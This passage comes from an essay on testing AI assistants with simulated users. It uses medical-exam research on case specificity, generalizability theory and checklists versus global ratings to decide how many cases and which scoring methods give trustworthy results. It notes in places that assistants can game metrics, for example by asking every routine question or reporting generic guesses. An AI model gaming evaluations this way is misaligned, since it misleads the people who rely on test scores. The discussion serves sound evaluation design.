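The first assistant tends to begin with a few sympathetic words. In 20 of the 70 conversations where it never asks about insurance, the simulated Dana answers, "Thanks. At least work is paying for my operation." This raises its score from 30% to 50%. Dana never volunteers this to the second assistant, but in 6 of the 30 conversations where that assistant does ask, Dana invents the answer "I'm on my wife's plan." The assistant reasonably writes the letter, and the tester, who is marking against the script, records a failure. Its score falls from 30% to 24%, so the 26-point gap between the assistants comes entirely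 from the simulated user's departures from the script.

If Dana had leaked the fact equally often to both assistants, both scores would have been too high, but the comparison would have been fairer. Errors that differ between assistants are more dangerous, and standard checks can miss them. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user so that it gave one agent more favorable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of checks detected the alteration. Testers should therefore report the simulated user's error rate separately for each assistant.

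Researchers should also have the same model play the user throughout a comparison. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

### A checking protocol

A tester could check a simulated user as follows:

1. **List the essential features of each case.** For Dana, these are her opening message, the hidden facts, what releases each one, and the subjects on which she may not invent anything. An error is critical if it reveals a hidden fact early or changes the right answer.
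2. **Rehearse.** Put the same questions to the simulated user 20 times each, including a greeting, an open question, a long list of questions and a request to see its instructions.
3. **Sample transcripts at random for every assistant.** One hundred each is a reasonable start.
4. **Have two people code each reply independently.** They can use the five labels from the study of actors, and shouldn't know which assistant they are reading.
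5. **Set a tolerance before scoring.** For example, allow critical errors in at most 3 of the 100 sampled conversations for any assistant.
6. **Discard and replace runs with critical errors.** If the errors exceed the tolerance, repair the simulated user and start again.

The sample has to be fairly large because a few clean transcripts are weak evidence. If *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no critical errors, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Thirty clean transcripts therefore rule out only rates above about 10%, while a hundred rule out rates above about 3%. Testers who want to report results for single cases should tolerate fewer errors, because even small errors affected medical students' results at that level.

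Double coding is necessary because people disagree about these labels. The two experts in the study by Emerson and colleagues gave the same label to 76.5% of the 1,104 answers that both coded after a practice round. But most answers were correct, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.501, which implies chance agreement of about 53%. Many disagreements were over whether a reply was correct or revealed slightly too much, the distinction that matters most for hidden facts. Coders would have less to disagree about if the script listed exactly which facts the simulated user may reveal in response to each kind of question.

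A model judge can reduce the number of transcripts people have to read, but its labels need checking too. Emerson and colleagues tried GPT-4o, which matched the experts' labels 67% of the time. Calling every answer correct would have matched 72%. Of the 278 answers GPT-4o flagged as giving too much, only 9% did. In a second method, the model wrote the ideal answer first and then compared it with the actor's. This found 81% of the answers that gave too much, but it flagged 555 answers in all and caught only 9% of the incorrect ones. Newer models may do much better than GPT-4o, which is now old, but a tester should confirm this on double-coded transcripts before relying on one.

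Discarding runs can introduce its own bias. An assistant that asks more questions gives the simulated user more chances to depart from the script, so it may lose more of its long, thorough conversations. Coders should decide which runs to discard before anyone scores the assistant, and should base the decision only on the simulated user's conduct. The tester should then check all the remaining conversations for critical errors, not only the sample, and publish the number of runs discarded for each assistant, along with scores with and without those runs. If the two sets of scores rank the assistants differently, the tester should fix the simulated user and rerun every conversation.

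## How many cases a trustworthy score needs

An assistant that asks Dana about her insurance in 90 of 100 conversations might rarely ask the user with the sponsored visa about immigration. Examiners of medical students have the same problem, which they call case specificity. How well a student does on one case only weakly predicts how well they will do on another.

A student's performance varies even between cases that seem closely related. Vu and Barrows report that it varies within a single specialty, and even between two patients who have the same diagnosis but different complaints, or the same complaint but different diagnoses. People perform similarly inconsistently on tests of military skills, writing and science, so AI assistants probably do too.

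### Knowledge, chance or general skill

Researchers disagree about the cause. The traditional explanation is that students know more about some conditions than others. A student who has seen several patients with gallstones knows what to ask the next one, but that experience doesn't help with a rash. Similarly, an assistant could know that people lose health insurance when they leave a job but miss a rarer consequence of resigning.

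*How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analyzed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each had about 35 written cases, followed by questions about them. About 80% of the error variance (variation that doesn't come from consistent differences between students) arose among questions within the same case. If knowing about a case's topic, such as gallstones, were decisive, a student would tend to get all the questions on that case right or all of them wrong. Perhaps students know how gallstones present but not how to treat them, which would make their knowledge specific to the question more than to the case.

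These were written questions, but *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* reports something similar for a Korean OSCE, where cases accounted for at most about 2% of the variance and items within cases for most of it. Some of the item variance may exist only because some checklist items are hard for everyone.

Others suspect that much of the inconsistency is due to chance. Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, compare testing clinical skill with measuring a thumb. Repeated measurements of a thumb agree closely because length is well defined and a ruler measures it well. Clinical skill is harder to define, and each OSCE station measures it only roughly, so a student's marks would vary between stations even if the student were equally good at everything.

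Schauber, Hecht and Nouns show how large this scatter can be in *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation*. They simulated 300 students answering 100 questions, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each simulated student had a single general ability, which set the chance of a right answer, and no special strengths or weaknesses. Differences between students still explained only 2.5% of the variance and differences between questions 25%, leaving 72.5% unexplained. Real medical examinations often leave 60% to 70% unexplained, and a share that large can't by itself prove or disprove that students' skills differ from case to case. The simulation also used single right-or-wrong answers, which are noisier than the mark for a whole station.

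There is also evidence of a general skill that carries across cases. *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance* (2008) studied 350 third-year students on five cases. General skills in history taking, physical examination and communication accounted for half of the variance the statistical model explained, and case-specific differences accounted for the rest.

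Unlike medical examiners, AI testers can repeat a case to find out whether an assistant failed by bad luck or reliably makes the same mistake. Running Dana's case again helps if the assistant did badly by bad luck. But if it reliably overlooks insurance, it will fail again, and the tester needs other cases to learn how typical that failure is.

### How reliable clinical examinations are

Examiners express reliability as a coefficient from 0 to 1. A coefficient near 0 means the ranking of students is mostly luck, and the closer it is to 1, the less the ranking would change with a different set of cases. *Assessing professional competence* gives 0.80 as the usual minimum and says a licensing examination needs more (Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005).

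Many examinations with actors fall short of that. The coefficients that Vu and Barrows collected ranged from 0.41 to 0.85, and most were around 0.50 to 0.60. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 values from 39 studies and found an average of 0.66 across stations.

Longer examinations give more reliable scores. In van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's example, an OSCE's reliability is 0.54 after one hour of testing, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after four and 0.90 after eight. One examination for surgical residents needed 38 stations to get above 0.80, according to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*. It took three hours, or about four and a half minutes per station.

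Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that the OSCE's reliability depends far more on the number of cases than on fixed cases and objective marking, which many people once credited for it. In their comparison, an unscripted oral examination about a real patient reached a reliability of 0.60 after an hour, slightly higher than the OSCE. They had only one study of each format, so the small difference means little, but standardization clearly wasn't essential. A tester who spends a month perfecting Dana would probably learn more from writing ten rougher cases, as long as the simulated users still hold back what they are meant to.

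### Why agreement within a station misleads

A single station can look more reliable than the whole examination. Brannick and colleagues found that items within one station ranked students more consistently (average reliability 0.78) than stations did across an examination (0.66). But the items within a station share a patient, a problem and usually an examiner, so a student who happens to know the disease or makes a good first impression does well on many of them at once.

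With AI assistants, the items can be even more closely linked. If an assistant never asks Dana about her insurance, it will usually miss the surgery too and then fail to change the letter. A checklist with ten items on these steps would be highly consistent, but it would mostly count one omission ten times. Agreement between two raters on every item would likewise show only that they scored Dana's case the same way.

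Brannick and colleagues found that scores for interpersonal skills were more reliable than scores for clinical skills within stations, but less reliable across them. A student can seem warm throughout one encounter and cold in the next. Getting someone to reveal a hidden fact depends partly on interpersonal skills, so testers should expect to need at least as many cases as an ordinary clinical examination does.

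### Whether five to ten stations are enough

A meta-analysis by Peng, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Impact of station number and duration time per station on the reliability*, appears to show that a short examination is best. It combined 26 values of Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it. Examinations with 5 to 10 stations of less than 10 minutes each had the highest average, 0.88.

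This is weak evidence for using few stations. Adding stations of the same kind to an examination should make it more reliable, so if the shorter examinations were more reliable, they probably differed in other ways. Their students may have varied more in ability, or their stations may have been more alike. The 26 individual values ranged from 0.43 to 0.93 and are too few to separate these influences.

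A better way to study examination length is to shorten a single examination. *Modeling Reliability and Validity Across OSCE Station Numbers in Final MBBS Exam* (Kumar, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, July 2026) did this with the marks of 485 students at the University of the West Indies, who had taken a 17-station final examination on three campuses in 2019. The researchers drew 2,000 random sets of 6, 8, 10 and 12 stations and recalculated the results as if the students had taken only those.

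| Campus | Students | Coefficient with 6 stations | Coefficient with 17 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 194 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 31 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Even with 17 stations, no campus reached 0.80. On the largest campus, 10 students failed the full examination and an average of about 21 would have failed with six stations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

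Kumar and colleagues still consider 10 to 12 stations workable if other quality controls are in place, partly because scores on the short versions correlated strongly with the full score. For six stations, the average correlation was at least 0.78 on every campus. But as they acknowledge, each short version is part of the full examination, so some correlation is automatic. If every mark were a random number of similar spread, six stations would correlate at about 0.59 with the 17-station total, and twelve at about 0.84. The coefficients in the table are a better guide, and suggest that ten cases are too few to rank students with any confidence.

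### Splitting a score into its sources

Generalizability theory is a method for working out how many cases a test needs. It divides the variation in a set of scores by source. Suppose several assistants each have several conversations on each of several cases, and every conversation gets a mark from 0 to 1. The marks can differ for four reasons:

- Some assistants are better overall.
- Some cases are harder for every assistant.
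- An assistant may do consistently better or worse on a particular case than its overall level and the case's difficulty would suggest. This is the examinee-by-case interaction, or case specificity in the strict sense.
- Chance and anything else the tester didn't measure make up the remainder. An assistant might ask about insurance in one run and not in the next.

If every assistant faces the same cases, a hard case lowers all their scores and leaves the ranking alone. The generalizability coefficient for a ranking therefore uses only the other three sources:

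$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ac}}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_r}{n_c\,n_r}}$$

Here *σ*²ₐ is the variance between assistants, *σ*²ₐ꜀ is the variance from the interaction and *σ*²ᵣ is the remainder. The test has *n*꜀ cases and runs each one *n*ᵣ times. Adding cases reduces the error from both the interaction and the remainder, but adding runs reduces only the error from the remainder.

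For an invented example, let the three variances be 0.010, 0.060 and 0.030.

| Design | Conversations per assistant | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, once each | 10 | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.006 + 0.003) | 0.53 |
| 10 cases, five times each | 50 | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.006 + 0.0006) | 0.60 |
| 50 cases, once each | 50 | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0012 + 0.0006) | 0.85 |

Fifty conversations are thus much more useful if each one uses a new case. With ten cases, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.010 / 0.016, or about 0.63, however often the tester runs them. Reaching 0.80 takes 36 cases if each case is run once.

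The formula can also estimate how many cases an existing examination would need to reach a given *G*, because *G* / (1 − *G*) grows in proportion to the number of cases. The examination at the largest West Indies campus had a *G* of 0.43 with 17 stations, so it would need about 90 to reach 0.80.

A pilot is needed to estimate the variances for a real test. Running six assistants through 12 cases three times each would take 216 conversations and give a rough estimate. Estimates from one test may not apply to another, even if the average scores are similar. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which language models averaged about 83%. Compared with the questions about whether an argument is valid, the questions about simple tables showed more variation between questions and less between repeated answers to the same question. Adding new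 questions would therefore help more with the tables, and repeating questions would help more with the arguments.

### Repeats are cheap, but cases are not

Experiments with language models also favor variety over repetition. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to use a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot, which used new questions until they ran out and then asked the same ones with different prompts. A tester who has run out of cases could reword Dana's opening message before repeating it unchanged.

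*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied generalizability theory to a test of AI preferences. Hung asked eight language models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, to see which they preferred. Each model answered in five question formats, five times per format. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covered five. The coefficient for how well a model's ranking of the outcomes would hold up with other formats was 0.348. Doubling the number of repeats would raise it to only 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.516. The same arithmetic applies to cases, because repeating one case, like repeating one format, can't average out its peculiarities.

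A tester might object that counting conversations is misleading, because a case costs far more to write than to run. This is a fair point, and it changes the best design. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of runs per case is roughly

$$n_r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of writing a case}}{\text{cost of running it once}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_{ac}}}$$

Suppose a case costs $200 to write and check, and $4 to run once with every assistant. With the variances above, the formula gives five runs per case. The tester could reach 0.80 with 27 cases for $5,940, instead of 36 cases with single runs for $7,344.

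Testers should also confirm that repeats are new conversations. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to score the same answers three times and at first found the scores almost perfectly consistent. But the service relaying the requests had been returning stored replies, and 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies. A tester who missed this would wrongly conclude that chance doesn't affect the scores.

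### Cases from one template

A language model can write 50 versions of Dana's case in a few minutes, with new names, employers and illnesses, but the versions won't be independent. An assistant that brings up health insurance with a billing coordinator who has a bad back will probably also bring it up with a chef who has a bad knee.

Suppose that, of the interaction variance of 0.060 in the example, 0.045 belongs to the template and only 0.015 to the individual case. Fifty cases from five templates, run once each, then give

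$$G = \frac{0.010}{0.010 + \dfrac{0.045}{5} + \dfrac{0.015}{50} + \dfrac{0.030}{50}} = 0.50$$

This is slightly worse than ten unrelated cases, even with five times as many conversations. If the tester wrongly treated the 50 conversations as unrelated, the formula would give 0.85. The control version of Dana's case also shares her template, so the tester should count the pair as one case when calculating reliability.

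### Ranking assistants and certifying one

A medical school may test hundreds of students, while Fajardo and colleagues tested nine language models. With so few examinees, the variance between them is very uncertain, and so is any coefficient that depends on it. If nine assistants took the 50-case test in the example and the estimated coefficient was 0.85, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.67 and 0.96.

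Anand met the same problem even with 42 AI systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each. Language models gave these systems about 350,000 scores on questions from several benchmarks. The margin of error for the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect:

$$D = 1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{ac}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_c\,n_r}\right)}$$

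This leaves out the variance between assistants, and Anand could estimate it to within about 7%. In the worked example, the smallest difference between two assistants that can be detected is about 23 percentage points with ten cases run five times each, and about 12 with fifty cases run once each. Anand collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat assistants, and all were smaller than the smallest difference MT-Bench could detect with a single model judge.

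These figures assume that both assistants get the same cases, so neither faces a harder set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing models question by question can sometimes reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

More cases can't correct every error. If the only model judge consistently favors one assistant, adding cases won't remove that bias. Anand calculated that MT-Bench could not reach 0.80 with one current-generation judge, however many questions it included.

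Certifying one assistant means comparing its score with a fixed standard, such as eliciting the hidden fact in 80% of conversations. Case difficulty matters here because a poor assistant could pass if the cases were easy. If differences in case difficulty add a variance of 0.040 to the example, the 95% margin of error with 50 cases run once each is about 10 points, so a score of 85% would not show that the assistant meets the standard for cases of this kind.

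A test that can't rank assistants reliably can still work for certification. If nine assistants all elicit the hidden fact about 10% of the time, the reliability coefficient will be close to zero because they barely differ, but the test will still clearly show that none of them meets the standard.

Ranking assistants and certifying them also call for different cases. A case that every assistant fails is useless for ranking. In a pilot with 15 systems, Anand kept only the questions that best separated them, which made the variance between systems roughly a hundred times larger, although the two sets of questions also differed in size. A certifier should not select cases this way, because doing so would remove the cases that every assistant fails.

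Sometimes a certifier cares about particular cases, whether or not they are typical. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. If an assistant must always ask about suicide when the user is giving away a dog, the tester needs many runs of that case. Three hundred runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that case is below about 1%, but not that the assistant notices other signs of danger.

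### Choosing cases from a blueprint

Fifty cases about resigning would give a precise score for resignations. Before writing cases to measure something broader, testers can draw up a blueprint that sets how many cases each part of the subject gets. *Students’ performance in the different clinical skills assessed in OSCE* describes how a blueprint in medicine spreads exam stations over both skills and course content. A sensible blueprint for hidden facts would cross what users want with why they hold something back. The entries below are invented examples of the hidden fact.

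| What the user wants | Doesn't see that it matters | Has had no reason to mention it | Fears being judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave a job | Their visa depends on it | They hope to return in a year | They are leaving because of a drinking problem |
| To lose weight | They take a drug that interacts with some foods | They work night shifts | They once had an eating disorder |
| To pay off a loan | It has an early repayment fee | They are expecting a baby | They gamble |
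| To rent an apartment | Moving would end a benefit | They may have to move again soon | A landlord has evicted them before |
| To write to a relative | The letter could affect a legal dispute | They have asked the same thing before | They owe the relative money |
| To set up a computer | Their child will use the same account | They handle patient records on it | They recently fell for a scam |

Two cases in each of the 18 cells would make 36, the number needed for a coefficient of 0.80 in the worked example. Different people should write the two cases in each cell, so that they don't become versions of one template. Each case also needs a harmless control.

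Equal numbers of cases in each cell make the results easy to compare but don't reflect how often real users have each problem. If a developer has good estimates of those frequencies, it can weight the cells by them. It may also want extra cases where a missed fact does serious harm, and should report these separately so that they don't distort the estimate for ordinary use.

Scores for individual rows and columns are less trustworthy because they rest on fewer cases. With the variances in the example, the coefficient is only 0.57 for a column of 12 cases and 0.40 for a row of six. An assistant that seems best at questions about money may just have been given six cases that suited it.

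## Checklists or overall judgements: how to score a conversation

Medical examiners score a conversation with either a checklist (marking specific actions as done or not done) or a global rating (one overall judgement of quality, for example on a scale from 1 to 5). They have argued about which to use since at least the 1990s. The choice also matters for AI assistants, because an assistant can earn a high checklist score by asking about everything, or a high global rating by sounding kind, and still not find out about Dana's operation.

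### What checklists are good for

A good checklist item leaves little to interpretation. UMass Med's *Sample Checklist* has a yes-or-no item for whether the student suggested a possible cause of the problem, with sentences that earn credit, such as "Given your symptoms I believe you may have a lung infection." The actor who fills it in doesn't have to know whether a lung infection is likely. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) note in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* that checklists are especially easy to use for raters who don't know the task well.

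Checklists also give more specific feedback than overall scores. A student who lost a mark for not asking about allergies knows what to do next time. Similarly, "never asks what the user might lose by resigning" is more useful to a developer than an average of 3.2 out of 5.

Checklists make the marking objective, but somebody has to choose the items, and examiners often haven't explained how they did it. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* cites a review of 29 papers on developing these examinations. Only 41% of the papers described how the checklist was developed, and only three reported using published evidence.

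### Experts who score below students

The main complaint about checklists is that they reward thoroughness for its own sake. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practicing family doctors interviewed two psychiatric patients played by actors. The practicing doctors got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores, probably because an experienced doctor who hears a telling detail follows it up and skips the rest of the standard questions, losing a mark for each.

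One way to try to improve a checklist is to find out what experts do differently. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, classified every utterance in interviews conducted by three groups of the same kind and size. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the family doctors said. Much of the rest was empathy, information and summaries, which earn no credit on a list of questions. But only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the differences were too subtle to count and classify.

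Global ratings also did better in an examination of surgical skill. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents at eight stations with models of operations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave global ratings, while another gave only global ratings. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the ratings that followed it and 0.85 for the ratings alone. The checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's ratings raised this to 71%. However, these raters were experts in the skill they were judging, and a rater who knows little about health insurance may not see what is wrong with Dana's letter.

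Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Wood and Pugh, two researchers at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that the belief that checklists are insensitive to expertise rested mainly on the two psychiatric cases from 1999. They compared checklist scores and ratings at 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Both scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and the ratings rose while the checklist scores did not at only one. But all of these doctors were still in training, while the ones who lost marks in 1999 were already in practice, so the shortcuts may develop later.

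Ilgen and colleagues combined results from 45 studies that used both methods in simulations:

| Average reliability | Global rating | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Between items within a station | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Checklist scores and overall judgements correlated at 0.76. Two raters using the same method agree only slightly better than that, so the methods seem to measure much the same thing. Overall judgements were more consistent between marks within a station, at 0.92, but this is less of an advantage than it looks because one good impression can raise every mark. The difference in consistency across stations is more useful to a tester, although the margins of error overlap. Most of the studies concerned surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anesthesia, so they provide only indirect evidence about interviews.

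*The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996) found no difference in reliability between detailed checklists and global ratings in an ordinary clinical examination. The study used checklists to assess 39 medical students and a single global rating per station to assess 57 others at the same eight stations. Raters agreed equally well under both methods, and scores were equally consistent across stations. A global rating takes far less work to prepare than eight checklists, which is a good argument for using it if the raters are competent.

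The claim that checklists can't recognize expertise is therefore too strong. The complaint about thoroughness still applies when a case depends on one hidden fact. If a checklist has 20 equally weighted items, an assistant that misses only the decisive one scores 95%.

### Repairing the checklist

The obvious fix is to keep only the items that matter. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) used six standardized patient cases from four Chicago-area medical schools, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked the items that help distinguish between the competing diagnoses. For a patient with chest pain, for example, they would probably keep a question about whether exercise brings it on and drop one about childhood vaccinations. Earlier research on physical examinations had found that scores from such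 short lists generalized better than scores from exhaustive ones.

Dana's case has two competing "diagnoses", since the control version of Dana has a new job and insurance through her wife. The checklist should include only items that help an assistant find out which Dana is writing. Asking who should receive the letter doesn't belong on it, because the answer wouldn't help tell the two apart.

Cade and Mueller (2023), in *Measuring the quality of an objective structured clinical examination*, discuss several other ways to improve checklists. A "key features" checklist covers only the essential steps of a task. Weighted items can give more credit for doing something well, with scores such as 0 for not done, 1 for done and 4 for done well, though Cade and Mueller warn that more complicated scoring doesn't make the result more valid. They advise against subtracting points for wrong answers,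 because this measures how willing a student is to take risks. Graded items may also help. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound with 45 doctors, a checklist with five-point items distinguished levels of expertise, as did a global rating.

The advice against negative marks is harder to follow with AI assistants because, unlike a student short of time, they lose almost nothing by covering everything. A commentator writing as allenlimd criticizes a medical benchmark on these grounds in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. One of its questions, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items, with no deduction for unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient has enough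 to eat. Only the question about food would have uncovered the problem for the underfed patient in the experiment by Weiner and colleagues.

A tester can discourage this without subtracting points for each question. The script can limit how many questions the user answers, as Dana's does, and the tester can report the number of questions next to the score. The tester should still subtract points for unneeded warnings and changes in the final answer.

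Examiners can also use both methods. Cade and Mueller recommend giving the global rating at the end of the station, after the checklist. It's better to report the two scores separately than to average them, because a high checklist score with a low rating is often a sign that the checklist is missing an item or includes a badly chosen one.

### Talk that sounds patient-centered

A tester could also measure how the assistant talks, rather than whether it finds out what it is supposed to. In the Roter Interaction Analysis System, a widely used method from 1977, a coder sorts everything the doctor and patient say into 40 categories, according to *Modifications to the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS) coding scheme*. The coder assigns each small unit of speech, often a single clause, to exactly one category, such as expressions of concern.

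Researchers then calculate a ratio that measures how patient-centered the conversation was. *Exploring patient-centered aspects of home care communication* describes a version whose numerator counts the patient's medical questions, statements that invite the patient to take part, and talk about feelings, lifestyle and social circumstances. The denominator includes the professional's medical questions, medical information and instructions. The score is higher when the professional talks more about the patient's life and less about medical matters.

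Weiner's group tested whether such scores reflect attention to what a patient needs. They applied the Roter system to the 399 visits in which actors played patients with asthma and other conditions, and compared the scores with whether the doctor's plan dealt with the patient's actual problem. None of the Roter measures they tried, including two summaries of patient-centeredness, distinguished visits with a suitable plan from visits without one.

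This makes sense given how the system works. Sympathy for the man who lost his job counts as emotional talk whether or not the doctor finds out that he can't afford his inhaler. A long chat about his children raises the score, but a blunt "Can you pay for this?" may add little. Finding no relationship doesn't prove there is none, and four cases that each depended on particular facts are a narrow test. Patients may value the talk for other reasons. Weiner and Schwartz also have a financial interest in the rival method. Still, a tester shouldn't use a score for caring language as a substitute for checking the plan.

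MedConceal draws some of its ten signals from the Roter system. This doesn't invalidate the benchmark, because a way of talking could encourage disclosure without leading to better plans.

### Measures for AI assistants

AI researchers have the complete text of the conversation and a list of the hidden facts, so they can count things that a medical examiner rarely counts. The table defines six such measures. A "finding" is something the assistant reports about the user when the tester asks, after the conversation, what it has learned.

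| Measure | Definition | What it rewards | How an assistant could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of asking | Share of conversations in which the assistant asks something before it answers | Not assuming that the request is complete | Ask everyone "Anything else?" |
| Facts per turn | Hidden facts the user reveals, divided by the assistant's messages | Choosing questions well | Put ten questions in one message, or stop after one easy fact |
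| Reveal rate | Share of all hidden facts that the user reveals | Getting the user to talk | Keep asking until nothing is left |
| Precision | Share of findings that are correct | Caution | Report only the safest finding |
| Recall | Share of all hidden facts that appear among the findings | Completeness | Report every common problem |
| Correct but never revealed | Share of correct findings that the user never stated (lower is better) | Relying on what the user said | Leave out good guesses |

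Han and colleagues use versions of the last four in MedConceal. Reveal rate and recall can differ widely. In longer conversations, one model got patients to reveal 93% of their concerns but accurately described only 6% of them in its findings. It may have failed to recognize what it heard, or just written a poor report. The assistant's answer matters more to the user than either number.

Precision and recall usually trade off against each other, so researchers often combine them:

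$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A conversation's score depends on who writes up the findings. Han and colleagues had human clinicians question the simulated patients and report what they had learned. The clinicians' findings had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.41. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the findings from the same conversations, precision fell to 0.50 and recall rose to 0.65. Since the questioning was identical, comparing clinicians' own reports with an AI assistant's would partly measure how readily each writes things down.

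The score also depends on how closely a finding must match the hidden concern. Han and colleagues score both the general type of concern (such as money) and the particular concern (such as the cost of travel from an island). An assistant can often guess the type, since MedConceal has only four types.

A correct guess isn't necessarily a fault, since a line about visas can help a user who never mentions a visa. But it doesn't show that the assistant elicited the information, so testers should count correct guesses separately from successes and failures.

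### Two conversations with Dana

Suppose two assistants receive Dana's request for a letter that takes effect today. Both conversations are invented and follow the rules in her script.

The first assistant asks Dana ten routine questions in three messages. It first asks who should receive the letter, whether her contract requires notice, whether she has another job, and whether she gets health insurance through work. Dana answers only two questions per message, so she names her manager and says she doesn't know whether she has to give notice. The assistant then asks how long she has worked there, whether she wants to give a reason, and whether she has unused vacation. She says she has worked there four years and doesn't want to give a reason. Finally, it asks about handing over her work, returning equipment, and anything else it should know. Dana tells it to just write the letter, and it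 writes an excellent one.

The second assistant asks what she meant by "before they do it for me", and Dana mentions her manager's threat. The assistant says that must be upsetting and asks whether she would lose anything by leaving today, such as health insurance she will need soon. Dana says she is having an operation in six weeks, paid for by the company's insurance. The assistant advises her to call the insurer and an employment lawyer before she resigns, and gives her a short, undated letter to keep in the meantime.

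Each assistant then reports what it found. The first assistant guesses that Dana's manager has threatened to fire her, and that she is unhappy with her pay, is owed vacation and is worried about her reference. Only the guess about the threat matches a hidden fact. The second assistant reports the threat, the operation and the insurance.

| Score | Ten routine questions | Two well-chosen questions |
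|---|---|---|
| Long checklist: the ten routine questions, a short and polite letter, the right date | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Short checklist: asks about the remark, learns of the operation, learns how she will pay, advises against resigning today, says what to do next | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Global rating by an expert who has read the script | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Asks before answering | Yes | Yes |
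| Reveal rate | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Facts per turn | 0 in 4 messages | 3 in 3 messages |
| Precision | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Recall | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Correct but never revealed | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

A sensible person could easily write the long checklist from a guide to resigning, and it includes health insurance. But an assistant gets credit just for asking about insurance, and the first assistant put that question fourth, where Dana never got to it. A better item would be "learns whether she depends on the company's insurance".

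A global rating can also fail here. A rater who saw only the conversation might give the first assistant 4 out of 5, because it was polite and thorough and delivered what Dana wanted. Raters need the script to see what the assistant missed.

The short checklist also has a weakness. Its author already knows the answer, so it can undervalue a good response that nobody planned for. For example, an assistant might immediately tell Dana to check her health coverage before she hands in the letter. It would get little credit for elicitation on the checklist, but an expert could still give the conversation a decent rating. This is a reason to have people read some conversations even when the checklist is good.

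### How well language models judge interviews

People can't read every conversation in a large test, so a language model usually does most of the scoring. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with experts. It used transcripts of ten recorded examinations, for which the experts had agreed on 174 scores. Each score, from 1 to 5, rated one aspect of the interview, such as whether the student avoided jargon.

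With a plain prompt or one of three more elaborate ones, the models matched the experts' score exactly 27% to 52% of the time and came within one point 67% to 91% of the time. Coming within one point is a looser test, since a judge that gave every student a 4 would pass it for every student the experts scored 3, 4 or 5. The models also sorted scores into "below proficient" (1 or 2) and "proficient" (3 to 5) with 75% to 91% accuracy, but high accuracy could also be easy to reach here if most students were proficient.

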